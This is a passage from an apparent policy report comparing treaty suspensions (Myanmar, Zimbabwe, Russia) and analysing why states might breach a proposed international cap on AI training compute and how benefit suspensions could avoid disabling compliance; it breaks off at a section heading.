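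Senator Jesse Helms defended the freeze by arguing that if America paid for Russia's treaty obligations, Moscow could spend its own money on illegal weapons. This fungibility argument has some force, but it holds only if Russia would otherwise have paid for the plant itself. Critics in Congress also complained that Russia had spent too little of its own money on the work. If they were right, withdrawing American money would mostly have left the plant unbuilt.

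A version of the restriction in Title 22 of the U.S. Code let the president release chemical weapons money by certifying that withholding it could undermine American security, which shows that Congress had seen this risk. The plant at Shchuch'ye had no such exception until October 2002, when Congress allowed a one-year waiver. Bush used it in January 2003, after more than three years with no money released. He had to waive the conditions again that December, according to the Arms Control Association, and Congress approved $200.3 million for the plant.

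The Chemical Weapons Convention originally gave Russia until April 2007 to destroy its stockpile, with a possible extension to 2012. Russia missed the April 2000 deadline for destroying the first 1 per cent, and in July 2002 Lugar complained that it was not destroying any of the stockpile. The Shchuch'ye plant opened in 2009, and Russia finished destroying its stockpile in September 2017.

The American funding freeze probably delayed the plant, but it can explain only part of a ten-year delay. Russia was short of funds and had started late. The United States, which had plenty of money and faced no such freeze, also missed the 2012 deadline and did not destroy its last chemical weapons until 2023.

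### Comparing the suspensions

| | Likely cause of the breach | Help that continued | Situation when help resumed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myanmar | Wilful | Help to carry out the inquiry's recommendations | New government and new laws, but some forced labour |
| Zimbabwe | Bad policy, then inability to pay | General policy advice | New power-sharing government, debt unpaid |
| Russia | Disputed, with a real shortage of money | Existing contracts and Energy Department projects | No known change in Russia's conduct |

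No government in these cases clearly gave way because it had lost technical assistance. Myanmar made its largest legal changes under a new government, and Zimbabwe made its largest economic policy changes under a new government too. Russia waited until the United States relented. An enforcement theorist could reply that training courses are a small thing to lose, and that a heavier penalty might have worked sooner. Zimbabwe made payments once it faced expulsion, which is some evidence for that view. But the reply implies that technical assistance is a poor benefit to suspend.

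Harm to capacity is easiest to see in Russia, where the Shchuch'ye plant could not be built without funding. In Zimbabwe, any harm from the suspension is hard to separate from the effects of the economic collapse. Myanmar is the only case where the suspending body deliberately exempted the help the state needed to comply, and the only one where the relevant capacity clearly improved during the suspension. The comparison is rough, because Myanmar mainly had to stop doing something, while Zimbabwe had to find money and Russia had to build a chemical plant.

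How long each suspension lasted seems to have depended partly on whom it harmed. The United States feared that terrorists would get hold of Russian weapons, and reopened most of its programme within eight months. The IMF could manage without Zimbabwe's payments and waited almost seven years. The ILO kept its restriction on Myanmar for thirteen years. It had exempted work on forced labour, so it was under less pressure to lift the rest.

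## Which account fits breaches of limits on AI

As of early December 2026, no treaty capped the development of AI, and governments were still discussing what common rules they might accept. On 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged them to develop a framework within a year for managing AI risks, with independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). He spoke in Barbados at the close of an AI safety summit, whose declaration, the Bridgetown Call to Action, asks governments, companies and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the Global South.

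The next day Guterres told the UN Security Council that states should agree on "common baselines" for the most advanced systems and on common ways to evaluate their risks, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). States could do both without limiting training. The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026) lists safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight as possible starting points.

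Companies have made promises too. In September, President Trump brought together several top executives, who signed an agreement that relies mainly on self-regulation, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026). A Council of Europe convention on AI has been open for signature since 2024, but it concerns human rights, democracy and the rule of law and does not limit training. There are no breaches of limits on AI to study, so any prediction about them has to start from a proposed text.

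### The draft agreement and its thresholds

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit, drafted a detailed agreement of fifteen articles. It is meant to stop anyone from building AI substantially smarter than humans at every mental task. The United States and China would lead the agreement through an Executive Council, and a technical body would run it from day to day. Scher and colleagues accept that governments do not yet have the political will for it.

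The draft would ban any training run above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. Runs between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. A separate limit of 10<sup>23</sup> would apply to further training of existing models. Anyone with more computing power than sixteen Nvidia H100s, a widely used AI chip, would have to keep their chips in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. They would take about a week to perform 10<sup>22</sup> operations and two years to perform 10<sup>24</sup>, so a group with too few chips to be monitored would in practice be too slow to break the ban.

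These limits would require large changes. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP to train, three times what the draft allows, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had exceeded the limit. Other proposals are looser. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) lists one that would ban training above 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP and two that would ban it only above 10<sup>27</sup>. Fewer developers would be tempted to break a looser cap, but it would also prevent less.

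Under the draft, members would presume that any unauthorised development that broke the training limits was aimed at superintelligence, even if a company had simply miscounted its operations. The ozone committee, by contrast, had to look for the possible causes of a breach.

Members could more easily break other provisions despite trying to comply. A member that discovered an illegal run on its territory would have to report and halt it. If another member accused it of a breach, it would have 36 hours to acknowledge the concern and five days to explain itself. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows ten days for a similar reply. Five days would be very little time for a ministry that first had to find out who was using the chips.

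### What each duty would require

The table lists the most likely cause of breach for each main duty. It separates duties to abstain, for which incapacity is rarely an excuse, from duties to regulate other people. These are predictions inferred from the draft and the record of other treaties.

| Duty | What the state must do | Likeliest cause of breach |
|---|---|---|
| No government training above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | Abstain | Choice |
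| No private training above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | Regulate developers | Choice where large developers are based, incapacity elsewhere |
| Report runs above 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP and wait for approval | Regulate developers, including small ones | Incapacity |
| Put groups of more than 16 H100-equivalents in monitored facilities within 120 days | Regulate chip owners | Delay at first, then incapacity |
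| Track new chips and control their sale | Regulate manufacturers and traders | Choice in producing states, incapacity in states that chips pass through |
| Admit inspectors | Mostly control its own conduct | Choice |
| Prevent restricted research | Regulate researchers | Ambiguity |
| Pass laws and set up an agency for research controls | Act through its own legislature and ministries | Delay |

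A government could hardly break the ban on training models of this size by accident, and it would need no money or engineers to comply. It would have a better excuse if a company did the training, because preventing that takes a suitable law and some way of checking what companies are doing. That excuse would be weak in the United States or China, where a few large developers do most of this work in data centres that are hard to miss.

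A numerical limit would leave less to argue about than a ban on "dangerous" models. But if the technical body exempted medical technology or self-driving vehicles, for example, members would still disagree about which projects qualified.

Smaller training runs, such as those at university laboratories and start-ups, could easily pass 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP. The developers would have to give officials access to all their training code and data, then wait for written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Many governments do not know who is training models on this scale. Slow approvals could also cause breaches if developers grew tired of waiting and started without permission.

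Many governments that wanted to comply would probably miss a 120-day deadline for moving existing chips into monitored facilities. Scher and colleagues think that governments could easily find a data centre with 100,000 chips, and could probably find one with 10,000 without much trouble. They are unsure about 1,000, and expect groups of fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find. Some monitored facilities would also need more space before they could take in chips from elsewhere. By comparison, START gave two superpowers seven years to cut their weapons.

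The draft's commentary discusses a staged version in which members would register the largest data centres first. This would suit slow but honest governments, but Scher and colleagues hesitate over it because it might also give dishonest ones more time to hide chips.

**New chips.** The supply chain has few companies. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the Taiwanese firm TSMC makes almost all advanced processors, the Dutch firm ASML is the only maker of the machines that print their finest circuits, and three firms make the fast memory the processors need. A government with one or two such firms on its territory could watch them closely, so if it failed to, that would probably be by choice, perhaps to protect exports. Once traders resell the chips, many more governments become responsible for them, and some have little experience with export controls.

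**Inspections.** If the Executive Council approved a challenge inspection, the host state would have 24 hours to open the suspected site, and a refusal would normally be deliberate. But the Council would decide by consensus, and its first members would be the United States and China, so either could veto an inspection of its own sites. Each would have to rely on its intelligence agencies and other monitoring to watch the other. Börzel and colleagues found that powerful EU members broke the rules most often, and the United States and China would have far more power over this agreement than any EU member has over the EU.

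The vaguest duty is to prevent research that would "materially advance toward ASI" (artificial superintelligence). Members could still allow AI research for specific uses such as medicine and climate science, but a scientist looking for a cheaper way to train a medical model might also find a cheaper way to train a general one. A special division would decide which research to prohibit and answer questions from researchers and governments, the sort of clarification that managerial theorists recommend. As Downs warned, a government could also use the vagueness to excuse work it had already decided to permit.

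Scher and colleagues estimate that about 5,000 researchers work at the leading AI companies and about 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences. Governments would find the company researchers easier to track.

If waiting posed a security risk, the head of the technical body could immediately tighten the training limits, the chip limit or the research boundaries, and the change could last up to thirty days without the Council's approval. A state could therefore comply one day and be in breach the next without changing what it was doing. The power makes sense for a fast-moving technology, but members would need some time to adjust before anyone treated their conduct as defiance.

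### Why states might cheat

The enforcement account predicts cheating where an agreement requires a lot of states and the gains from breaking it are large. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) explains why the gains from breaking limits on AI might be large. A developer would keep most of the benefits of a more capable model, while everyone would share the risk of a catastrophe. A government that thought the risk was fairly small might go ahead with development on its own, even if it would have preferred everyone to stop.

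Scher and Thiergart therefore assume that violators would be states spending billions of dollars on AI, and perhaps billions more on defeating inspection. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, also look for methods that would work against states determined to hide a breach. These are sensible assumptions for designing an inspection system, but they are not evidence of how often states would cheat or what share of breaches would be mistakes.

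History provides somewhat better evidence. Scher and colleagues cite the Washington Naval Treaty as a precedent for setting a limit below what states already have, because it required navies to scrap dozens of large ships. They add that a precedent shows only that states can agree to such a rule, not that it will work. Japan and Italy broke the treaty's limit on cruisers, apparently on purpose.

A government might also be tempted to cheat if it could benefit before the others responded. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, puts American models about seven months ahead of Chinese ones and reports that the fastest construction of a leading data centre took around four months. A state that broke the agreement using chips it already had could move faster. If the others took a year to confirm the breach and agree on a response, the violator might already have what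 it wanted.

Finke also thinks that if members of such an agreement could not shut down each other's AI infrastructure, they would comply mainly to protect their reputations. He expects governments to become more likely to break the agreement if it leaves them too little control over their own affairs, and thinks they would reach that point quickly if little besides reputation held them to it. If so, intrusive inspection could make cheating easier to detect but also give governments another reason to cheat or leave.

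A government could also choose to breach the cap without training a model itself. If its largest AI company wanted a bigger model, ministers could leave the inspectorate short of staff and then claim they were unable to enforce the cap. Norway's missed air pollution limit shows how a domestic industry can lead a government to breach a limit without any plan to deceive other countries.

### Whether shared danger would be enough

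Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that states would rarely need to enforce a treaty against superintelligence. They start by assuming, as people who want the United States to race for superintelligence usually do, that it would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage and that governments are rational and understand this.

A government that held both beliefs would have good reason to attack a rival's project before the rival could finish it. The racing state would also risk losing control of a system powerful enough to defeat any army. Even if it kept control, the few people in charge of the system would gain enormous power over their own country. Racing would therefore endanger the racing state as well as its rivals, so both sides should prefer that nobody race.

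Game theorists call this a trust dilemma. Each side prefers to cooperate if it expects the other to, unlike in the prisoner's dilemma. Katzke and Futerman give each state a payoff of 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. Their description implies that a state racing alone gets 2 and a state holding back alone gets 0, though their printed table appears to swap these two figures.

If the chance that the rival holds back is *p*, holding back is worth 10*p* on average and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. Holding back is better whenever *p* is greater than 1/9, or about 11 per cent. A government would need very little trust in its rival, which is why Katzke and Futerman think that verification could be "far from perfect" and still work.

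This result depends heavily on how little a state gains by racing alone. The next table, calculated for this report, changes only the size of that gain.

| Value of racing alone | How likely the rival's restraint must be before holding back is better |
|---|---|
| 2 | More than 11% |
| 6 | More than 20% |
| 9 | More than 50% |
| 10 or more | Holding back is never better |

Above 10, the game is a prisoner's dilemma and the argument for penalties fully applies again. A government could reach such a figure if it were optimistic about its own engineers. Katzke and Futerman give an example in which the United States sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build it if the United States does not. They expect a government in that position to build it.

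Their two starting beliefs are also open to doubt. They assume these beliefs without defending them because they want to answer people who already share them. Scher and colleagues thought that neither the US nor the Chinese government was worried enough in mid-2025 to accept a halt. Both would presumably have to become more worried before signing, but other states might join to get access to chips or avoid sanctions. A later government might also take the danger less seriously than the one that signed.

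More basically, the argument concerns superintelligence, while the draft would ban much smaller projects as a precaution. Scher and colleagues set their limit below the level at which they expect current methods to produce dangerous models. A company that trained a model at twice the limit would probably keep control of it and could earn a lot of money from it. Katzke and Futerman doubt that arms control could cover AI in general, because military and civilian uses are so hard to tell apart. Shared danger might therefore deter the last step towards superintelligence without deterring many of the earlier steps that the draft prohibits.

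Their model also treats each state as a single decision-maker, so it has little bearing on a government that wants to comply but cannot control its companies. Their suggestion that the prospect of war "may be enforcement enough" relies on an unwritten penalty, as Cold War arms agreements may have done.

The argument is more useful for explaining why a government might break the cap out of fear that its rival was already doing so. Such a breach would be wilful, but a heavier penalty might do little to prevent it, because the government would be comparing the penalty with the prospect of military defeat. Reliable inspection could reassure the government that its rival was complying, so the transparency that managerial theorists recommend for other reasons would probably help here too.

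### Legal authority in states without frontier developers

Most states that joined a treaty limiting AI would have no company building the most advanced models. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, looked at twenty such jurisdictions, including the European Union as a whole, for rules on general-purpose AI that cover assessing risks, evaluating models, prohibiting certain conduct and reporting serious incidents.

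Sixteen of the twenty had rules in at least three of these areas, but only 22 per cent of all provisions were in binding law. Four in five of the responsible bodies had mandates older than general-purpose AI. Almost none of the bodies that evaluate models had the power to act on their findings. Outside the EU, no jurisdiction legally required developers to have their models evaluated.

These governments would therefore start with a serious gap in their capacity. An inspector who can test a model but cannot stop a company from training it would be of limited use under the draft. But the survey does not show that governments are unable to fill the gap, since none of them has promised to cap training, and some may have seen little point in regulating models that foreign companies build abroad. If a state signed and then failed to pass the necessary law, this would look like delay at first, but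 after several years it would look more like a choice.

Schwab and colleagues count a country as hosting a frontier developer only if a company based there has trained a model with more than about 10<sup>26</sup> operations, a threshold they take from a California law. The French company Mistral AI and the Canadian company Cohere fall below it. The threshold is a hundred times the limit in the draft, so a country with no frontier developer by this definition could still have companies that want to exceed the draft's limit.

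### Finding the chips

A state cannot regulate chips that it cannot find. Koopmanschap and Barten use figures from Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI, to estimate how many of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips outsiders can trace. Epoch AI linked 15.7 million, or about 78 per cent, to the companies that own them. It attributed 1.12 million of the rest to China and 3.36 million to a mixture of smaller and unknown owners. It matched only 15 per cent of all the chips to particular sites.

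Governments could do more than these numbers suggest. Epoch AI was looking for large facilities and used public sources, while a government can demand sales records, require owners to register and send officials to check. But the numbers also show how much work remains, because an inspector who knows only that a company owns a million chips does not know which buildings to visit.

Koopmanschap and Barten think satellite images can reliably identify data centres with about 10,000 H100-equivalents or more, but that detection gets much harder below that size. The draft would require members to register groups of chips more than 600 times smaller. On Scher and colleagues' assumptions about speed, 1,000 H100s could reach the 10<sup>24</sup> limit in about twelve days. Foreign observers might therefore miss a data centre that could break the ban within a fortnight, and would have to rely on the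 host government to find out about it.

Chip smuggling shows that even a rich and willing government can lose track of the chips it controls. The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China, but in December 2025 its Justice Department announced that it had broken up a network accused of exporting, or trying to export, at least $160 million worth of restricted Nvidia chips. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips to China in 2024. It also noted that the US agency in charge of these controls had only one export control officer for Southeast Asia and Australia.

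The wide range of that estimate is a sign of weak monitoring. If the United States cannot stop this trade with its laws and intelligence agencies, other members should be slow to assume that a poorer state deliberately let the chips pass through. But a government that knew its own companies were buying smuggled chips would have less of an excuse.

Even the leading states lack some of the tools they would need. Baker and colleagues describe six ways to check how people use large numbers of AI chips. Three rely on security features in the chips or in devices attached to them, and states determined to cheat could probably get around these until engineers solve a list of open problems. The other three are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and national intelligence. States could use these much sooner, but it is unclear how well they would work.

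The draft requires owners to switch off chips that members can find but cannot reliably monitor, and requires factories that nobody can track to stop making AI chips. A state could therefore meet these duties without advanced technology by accepting a complete halt, so incapacity would be a weaker excuse than it first appears. A halt could do great harm, especially to hospitals or companies that relied on the chips for permitted work. A government that kept the chips running would be breaching the treaty by choice, but that would be more understandable than secretly training a banned model.

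### Which states would breach which duties

The enforcement account fits the United States and China best. They have the largest developers, capable security agencies and the most to gain from being ahead. If one of their big data centres exceeded the training limit, the other members would have good reason to suspect that the government had decided to break it, or at least had decided not to look. The managerial account would still apply to disputes about research and to small groups of chips, which even these governments would struggle to find.

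States that make chips or chipmaking machines are in a similar position on exports, because they have few companies to supervise and a commercial reason to be lenient. Scher and colleagues suggest that Taiwan could declare itself bound by the agreement without joining, as it has done with the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

In countries with many data centres but weak AI laws, the first breaches would probably come from delays and gaps in legal authority. France and Canada might also face pressure from national companies, so wilful breach would be possible there. In poorer states with few chips, incapacity would be the most likely reason for a missing register or an unreported training run. A single failure in one of these states would usually matter less, unless a foreign developer had moved there for its weak supervision.

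Members would still have to judge individual cases. The duty to report and halt an illegal run would give them an early test, since any government can order a company to stop once it knows about the run. A government that reported the run promptly and asked for help would look very different from one that knew about it for months and did nothing.

### How falling compute needs would change the answer

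All these predictions assume that training a capable model takes a lot of computation. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the amount needed to reach a given level of ability has fallen by a factor of three each year as researchers find better methods. The table shows how the computation needed to train a model that takes 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP today would fall if that trend continued. The draft restricts research in order to slow this trend.

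| Years from now | Compute needed for the same ability | Time on sixteen H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | 2 years |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP | 8 months |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP | 81 days |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP | 27 days |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP | 9 days |

After four years, a group of chips too small to need monitoring could produce in nine days what would once have taken it two years. Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that a single invention, the transformer design behind modern language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of about seven.

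The members could respond by lowering both the training limit and the chip limit, but they would then have many more people to regulate. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for unregistered chips to fail first, while monitoring known chips and tracking new ones would remain workable for longer. As that search failed, more governments would break the agreement because they did not know what was happening on their own territory, and incapacity would become a more common cause of breach.

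Deliberate cheating would also become easier. In the earlier model of threat and return, halving the chance of detection would cut the full threat from 14.4 to 7.2, which is less than the 10 that the state saves by not complying. Katzke and Futerman accept that controlling superintelligence would be harder if developers no longer needed enormous data centres.

A host government would find it difficult to overlook a training run in one of today's largest data centres, but its officials could honestly miss one on a few dozen chips. If illegal runs could be that small, they would give the other members weaker evidence of a government's intentions. The ban on private training would then be more like a limit on sulphur emissions than a ban on nuclear tests.

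## Suspending AI benefits without disabling compliance

Members of a treaty limiting AI would often be unsure why a state had broken it, so they would need penalties that did little damage if they guessed wrong. The benefits they could take away would depend on what the treaty had given the state. Existing proposals offer states many rewards for joining but very little help with complying.

### Benefits and penalties in AI proposals

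In the draft by Scher and colleagues, the main benefit of membership is permission to own AI chips. Only members could own or run chips that might lead to superintelligence if unsupervised. The technical body would normally approve chip sales between members and refuse sales to outsiders. Members would find it harder to buy chipmaking equipment, since a factory can keep making new chips, while each chip is useful for only a few years. The Executive Council would have to approve equipment sales unanimously, after considering whether the buyer might divert the equipment or leave the agreement.

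Outsiders could still rent chips in member countries over the internet (cloud computing). Scher and colleagues suggest that members could end this too, and stop outsiders from using AI models through online services. They also discuss hardware locks that would disable chips unless several members kept renewing a licence. The locks are meant to discourage states from leaving, but they are not in the draft. The draft does allow for remote switches that would let the Council disable chips if it could not verify compliance.

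If the Council found a violation, it could require more monitoring, make the state give up hardware, call for sanctions or recommend "protective actions", which range from cyberattacks to military strikes on data centres. Except in emergencies, measures such as trade restrictions and visa bans would come first. Most members would have no vote to suspend, because only the Council makes decisions and it starts with two members.

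None of the draft's fifteen articles provides money, training or equipment for a member that cannot comply without them. The closest it comes is a remark in an appendix that governments could "optionally enlist external assistance" to find chips, with no indication of who would provide or pay for it. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a related text on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, goes a little further by letting members contribute to each other's capacity-building, loosely modelled on a network of nuclear security centres. These contributions would be voluntary, so a poor state could not count on them.

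Other proposals focus on sharing the gains from AI. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, review several that would let only an international laboratory build the most powerful models. One of these, *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023), would distribute the benefits of the laboratory's research among member states. Another proposal, by Robert Trager and others, would certify countries that regulate AI properly and restrict trade with the rest. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) suggests a body that would buy or develop AI systems and supply them to people the industry serves poorly.

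*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed account of such benefits. Leading countries could share the resources for building AI, access to finished systems, and money, and could make these conditional on cooperation on safety. But the paper discusses training people mainly as a way to build up a country's AI industry, and an inspectorate needs different skills.

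### Rewards, assistance and benefits that are both

The table sorts the main benefits by what they would do for a state with few inspectors of its own. The last two rows list help that such a state would need under the Scher draft but that the draft does not provide.

| Benefit | Reward or assistance | Use in forbidden work |
|---|---|---|
| New AI chips | Reward | High |
| Chipmaking equipment | Reward | High, after some years |
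| Access to finished models | Mostly reward | Some, in research |
| Share of AI profits | Reward, unless tied to compliance work | High, because money is fungible |
| Cloud computing | Either | High, unless the provider monitors it |
| Training for data centre inspectors | Assistance | Some |
| Chip registry, cameras and seals | Assistance | Very low |
| Help with drafting laws | Assistance | None |

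Training for inspectors is hard to classify. To tell whether chips are training a new model or running an existing one, an inspector can measure how much power they use and how much data passes between them. Someone who understands these signs well could also help to organise a training run or disguise one. A basic course could cover counting chips, checking serial numbers, reading power meters and fitting seals without explaining how to spread a training run across thousands of chips, but its graduates would be less able to detect sophisticated cheating.

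People keep what they have learned even if a treaty body later cancels their course, so the body has to decide what to teach before any breach occurs. Some graduates will also leave the country. Dennis and colleagues cite a report that only a fifth of the AI researchers trained in India were still there in 2022.

Shared computing raises a similar problem. Inspectors can check a data centre's account of its work by rerunning part of that work and comparing the results, but the chips they need for this can also train models. An inspectorate with 1,000 H100s could break the training limit within a fortnight. Letting the inspectorate rent time on chips in another country would be safer, because the provider could check what kind of work the inspectorate was running. Dennis and colleagues also point out that providers can adjust or withdraw cloud access as needed. They could not do the same with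 a model that users had already downloaded.

### Diagnosing a breach before punishing it

Under the draft, the Council has to decide only whether a violation occurred. A better rule would also require it to identify the likely cause, as the ozone committee must, before suspending benefits as a punishment. The Council could check whether the government had passed a law on reporting chips, requested sales records from suppliers, admitted inspectors promptly and used any earlier help.

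The project could finish while the Council was still investigating. The accused state has five days to explain itself and another 24 hours to admit inspectors, so the process would take at least six days even if the Council decided instantly. The table shows how much training could happen in that time. The middle column follows Scher and colleagues' assumptions, and the last applies the same arithmetic to a run a hundred times larger.

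| H100 chips | Time to reach the 10<sup>24</sup> limit | Time to reach 10<sup>26</sup> |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 hours | 12 days |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | 4 months |
| 1,000 | 12 days | 3 years |
| 100 | 4 months | 32 years |

In six days, 10,000 chips could do about five times as much training as the draft allows. A diagnosis that took two months would be far too slow for the largest data centres.

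The Council can stop a run without knowing why it is happening. The draft already requires a government to halt an illegal run when it discovers one, and owners must switch off chips that the technical body cannot properly monitor. Switching off chips is reversible and need not imply guilt, so it can happen before the Council finds out why the run is happening. If the government refused, the Council would have strong evidence of its intentions.

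If a government did refuse, suspending its benefits would probably not stop the run in time either, because a ban on new chip sales does not affect chips already running. The other members would have to use remote switches, if the chips had them, or consider the draft's protective actions.

A dishonest government could also prolong the diagnosis by feigning incapacity. The treaty could set a deadline of perhaps thirty days for the state to show what it had tried to do. If it had shown nothing by then, the Council could treat the breach as wilful and suspend only the reward benefits. An honest but disorganised government that was misjudged would then still have everything it needed to comply.

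### Keeping compliance assistance in place

The treaty could exempt compliance assistance from any suspension, as the ILO did with Myanmar. Dennis and colleagues warn that suddenly withdrawing AI benefits could leave a country more vulnerable than before. Their warning is about AI benefits in general, but it applies to monitoring too. If a government kept its chip registry on rented foreign computers and the provider cut off access, the government could lose track of chips it had already found.

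The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), led by researchers from the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the University of Cambridge, argues more broadly that the zero-sum thinking behind export controls weakens countries' "capability and willingness" to take part in governing AI. This is plausible, but the passage offers no evidence about particular countries. Many of the contributors also work for Chinese institutions and companies, which have an interest in ending the controls.

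The case against an exemption is stronger for AI than for most treaties because help with monitoring can be very similar to help with development. A government that had just run a forbidden project might send that project's engineers to the inspectors' course. The exemption should therefore cover only a short list of tasks, such as keeping the registry, drafting laws, and fitting seals and meters. Advanced training and general-purpose computing would stay off the list unless the technical body controlled how the state used them.

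An exemption also reduces what a state would lose by cheating. In the earlier model of threat and return, members could make up for this by putting another reward at stake. They could do that here for a state that wanted more chips, but not for one that already had plenty.

### Suspending benefits in stages

Members could first suspend the benefits that would make the breach worse. The technical body has to approve every transfer of chips, so it could start by withholding approval for new transfers. It could then cut off cloud computing and access to models, first for the organisations involved in the breach and later for the whole country. Making the state give up chips it already owned would come last. Suspending benefits in stages would let the Council stop once the state corrected the problem, and would do less harm to uninvolved hospitals and businesses.

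A government planning to cheat would know the stages in advance, so it could buy extra chips before starting its project and accept the loss of new ones. The first stage would then hurt it only as its existing chips aged, which might take years. The treaty should therefore let the Council skip stages when a government itself has trained a model above the limit, and keep the slower sequence for failures to register chips or regulate companies.

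A staged response would also help with breaches that look like incapacity at first. The ozone treaty's members gave Mauritania help and time before threatening its funding. An AI treaty could offer a state six months of help with its registry, then suspend chip sales if the government had not used that help.

### Setting terms for restoration

The draft has clearer rules for ending an attack than for ending a sanction. A state that takes protective action must announce what would make it stop, and must stop once the coalition certifies that the dangerous activity has ended. The draft has no equivalent rules for lifting sanctions or returning hardware, so a government may not know how to regain its benefits, which would give it less reason to try.

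The terms should describe steps that the government can take and inspectors can check. The government might have to seal the chips involved, hand over records of the run and submit two complete chip registers in a row. Since the draft requires a new register at least every ninety days, an honest government could meet the last condition in about six months.

Such terms may be too generous to a government that has already trained a forbidden model. The finished model is a file, and no inspector can prove that nobody kept a copy. The government could meet every condition, get its benefits back and still have the model. Members could respond by restoring cloud access first, chip sales only after a long period of close inspection, and chipmaking equipment last. This would limit what the government could do with any copy it kept.

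The Council's voting rule is another obstacle. If lifting a suspension requires consensus, either the United States or China could keep it going indefinitely for reasons unrelated to AI. Making suspensions lapse after a year unless the Council renewed them would create the opposite problem, because renewal would also require consensus and either country could free an ally that had not changed its behaviour. A better rule than either would end a suspension once the technical body certified that the state had met the published terms, provided the Council could not veto the certificate.

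### Replacing aid with treaty staff

If members do not trust a government, the treaty body can do the compliance work itself. Its staff could count the chips, maintain the cameras and keep the register. The government would receive no money to divert and no advanced training to misuse, and monitoring would continue during the suspension.

This works only if the government lets the staff in. Myanmar's military authorities obstructed the ILO's staff over visas, and a government hiding a training project would have more reason to obstruct them. It could also object that the staff were spies. This objection would be hard to dismiss, because the draft requires the technical body to give the American and Chinese verification efforts all the information it receives. A third country might reasonably fear that its military or commercial secrets would reach both.

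Staff from abroad also do little to build the country's own capacity, so if they left after five years, the government might be no better at finding chips than before. They could reduce this problem by working alongside a few local officials the treaty body had approved and handing over simple tasks first. If a government only lacked skilled people, training its officials from the start would be cheaper and more useful.

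### A registry that missed a private cluster

Suppose a country with a small technology industry joins the agreement. Its government passes a reporting law, asks suppliers for their sales records and submits a register on day 120, as the draft requires. A month later, a whistleblower reveals that a private company has 64 unregistered H100s in a rented warehouse. The government has breached its duty to find every group of more than sixteen.

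The draft agreement itself contains a reason for leniency. Its main text gives authorities 120 days to find all the groups of between 16 and 100 chips, but in an appendix Scher and colleagues expect this to take up to two years. The government could therefore have broken the agreement while performing as well as they expected.

Officials should switch off and seal the chips on the first day, because nobody yet knows what the company was doing. At the speeds the draft assumes, 64 chips would take about six months to reach the 10<sup>24</sup> limit, so the company could not have reached it in five months if it started when the agreement took effect. But it would have passed the reporting threshold in two days and could have exceeded the lower limit on further training of existing models in less than three weeks, so inspectors would need to see its records.

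If the government opens the warehouse at once and its files show a serious search, the Council has no wilful breach to punish. It should keep helping with the registry and perhaps lend specialists who can trace second-hand chips. It might still delay new chip sales to the country until the registry matched suppliers' records, since a government that cannot track its existing chips will struggle to track more. The government would see this as a penalty, so the Council should explain that the delay was a precaution and set a date to review it.

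The diagnosis could change if inspectors learned that a minister's brother owned the company, or that the registry office had ignored two tips about the warehouse. The Council would then have reason to suspend reward benefits, but it should still continue the registry help. Treaty staff could take over the work from the officials who had ignored the tips.

### A government that trained a forbidden model

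In another country, a defence ministry secretly uses 10,000 H100s to train a model. The other members find out after forty days, when the run has used about 34 times the computation the draft allows. The ministry has the engineers and the money, and it controls the chips.

The Council should demand an immediate shutdown and an inspection within 24 hours. It can diagnose the cause quickly, because a ministry would not run 10,000 chips for forty days by mistake. It would only need to check whether the technical body had approved an exception and whether the country's leaders knew about the project. If the leaders did not know, they could show it by closing the site and letting inspectors question the staff.

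If the leaders had approved the run, the Council could skip the early stages and suspend chip sales, equipment, cloud computing and access to models all at once. It could also require the ministry to give up the chips. Monitoring of the country's other data centres should continue, because the government might try to resume the work there, but the technical body's staff should do it themselves. The ministry's engineers should lose access to advanced training courses.

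The government might then expel the inspectors and continue. Exempting monitoring help from the suspension would not prevent this, and members would have to choose between heavier sanctions and force. But if the government later changed its mind, or a new one took office, the chip registers and trained civilian inspectors would still be there. Destroying them would have added little to the punishment, because a government that had planned a secret training project would care little about losing a course on chip registers.

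### States that need no help

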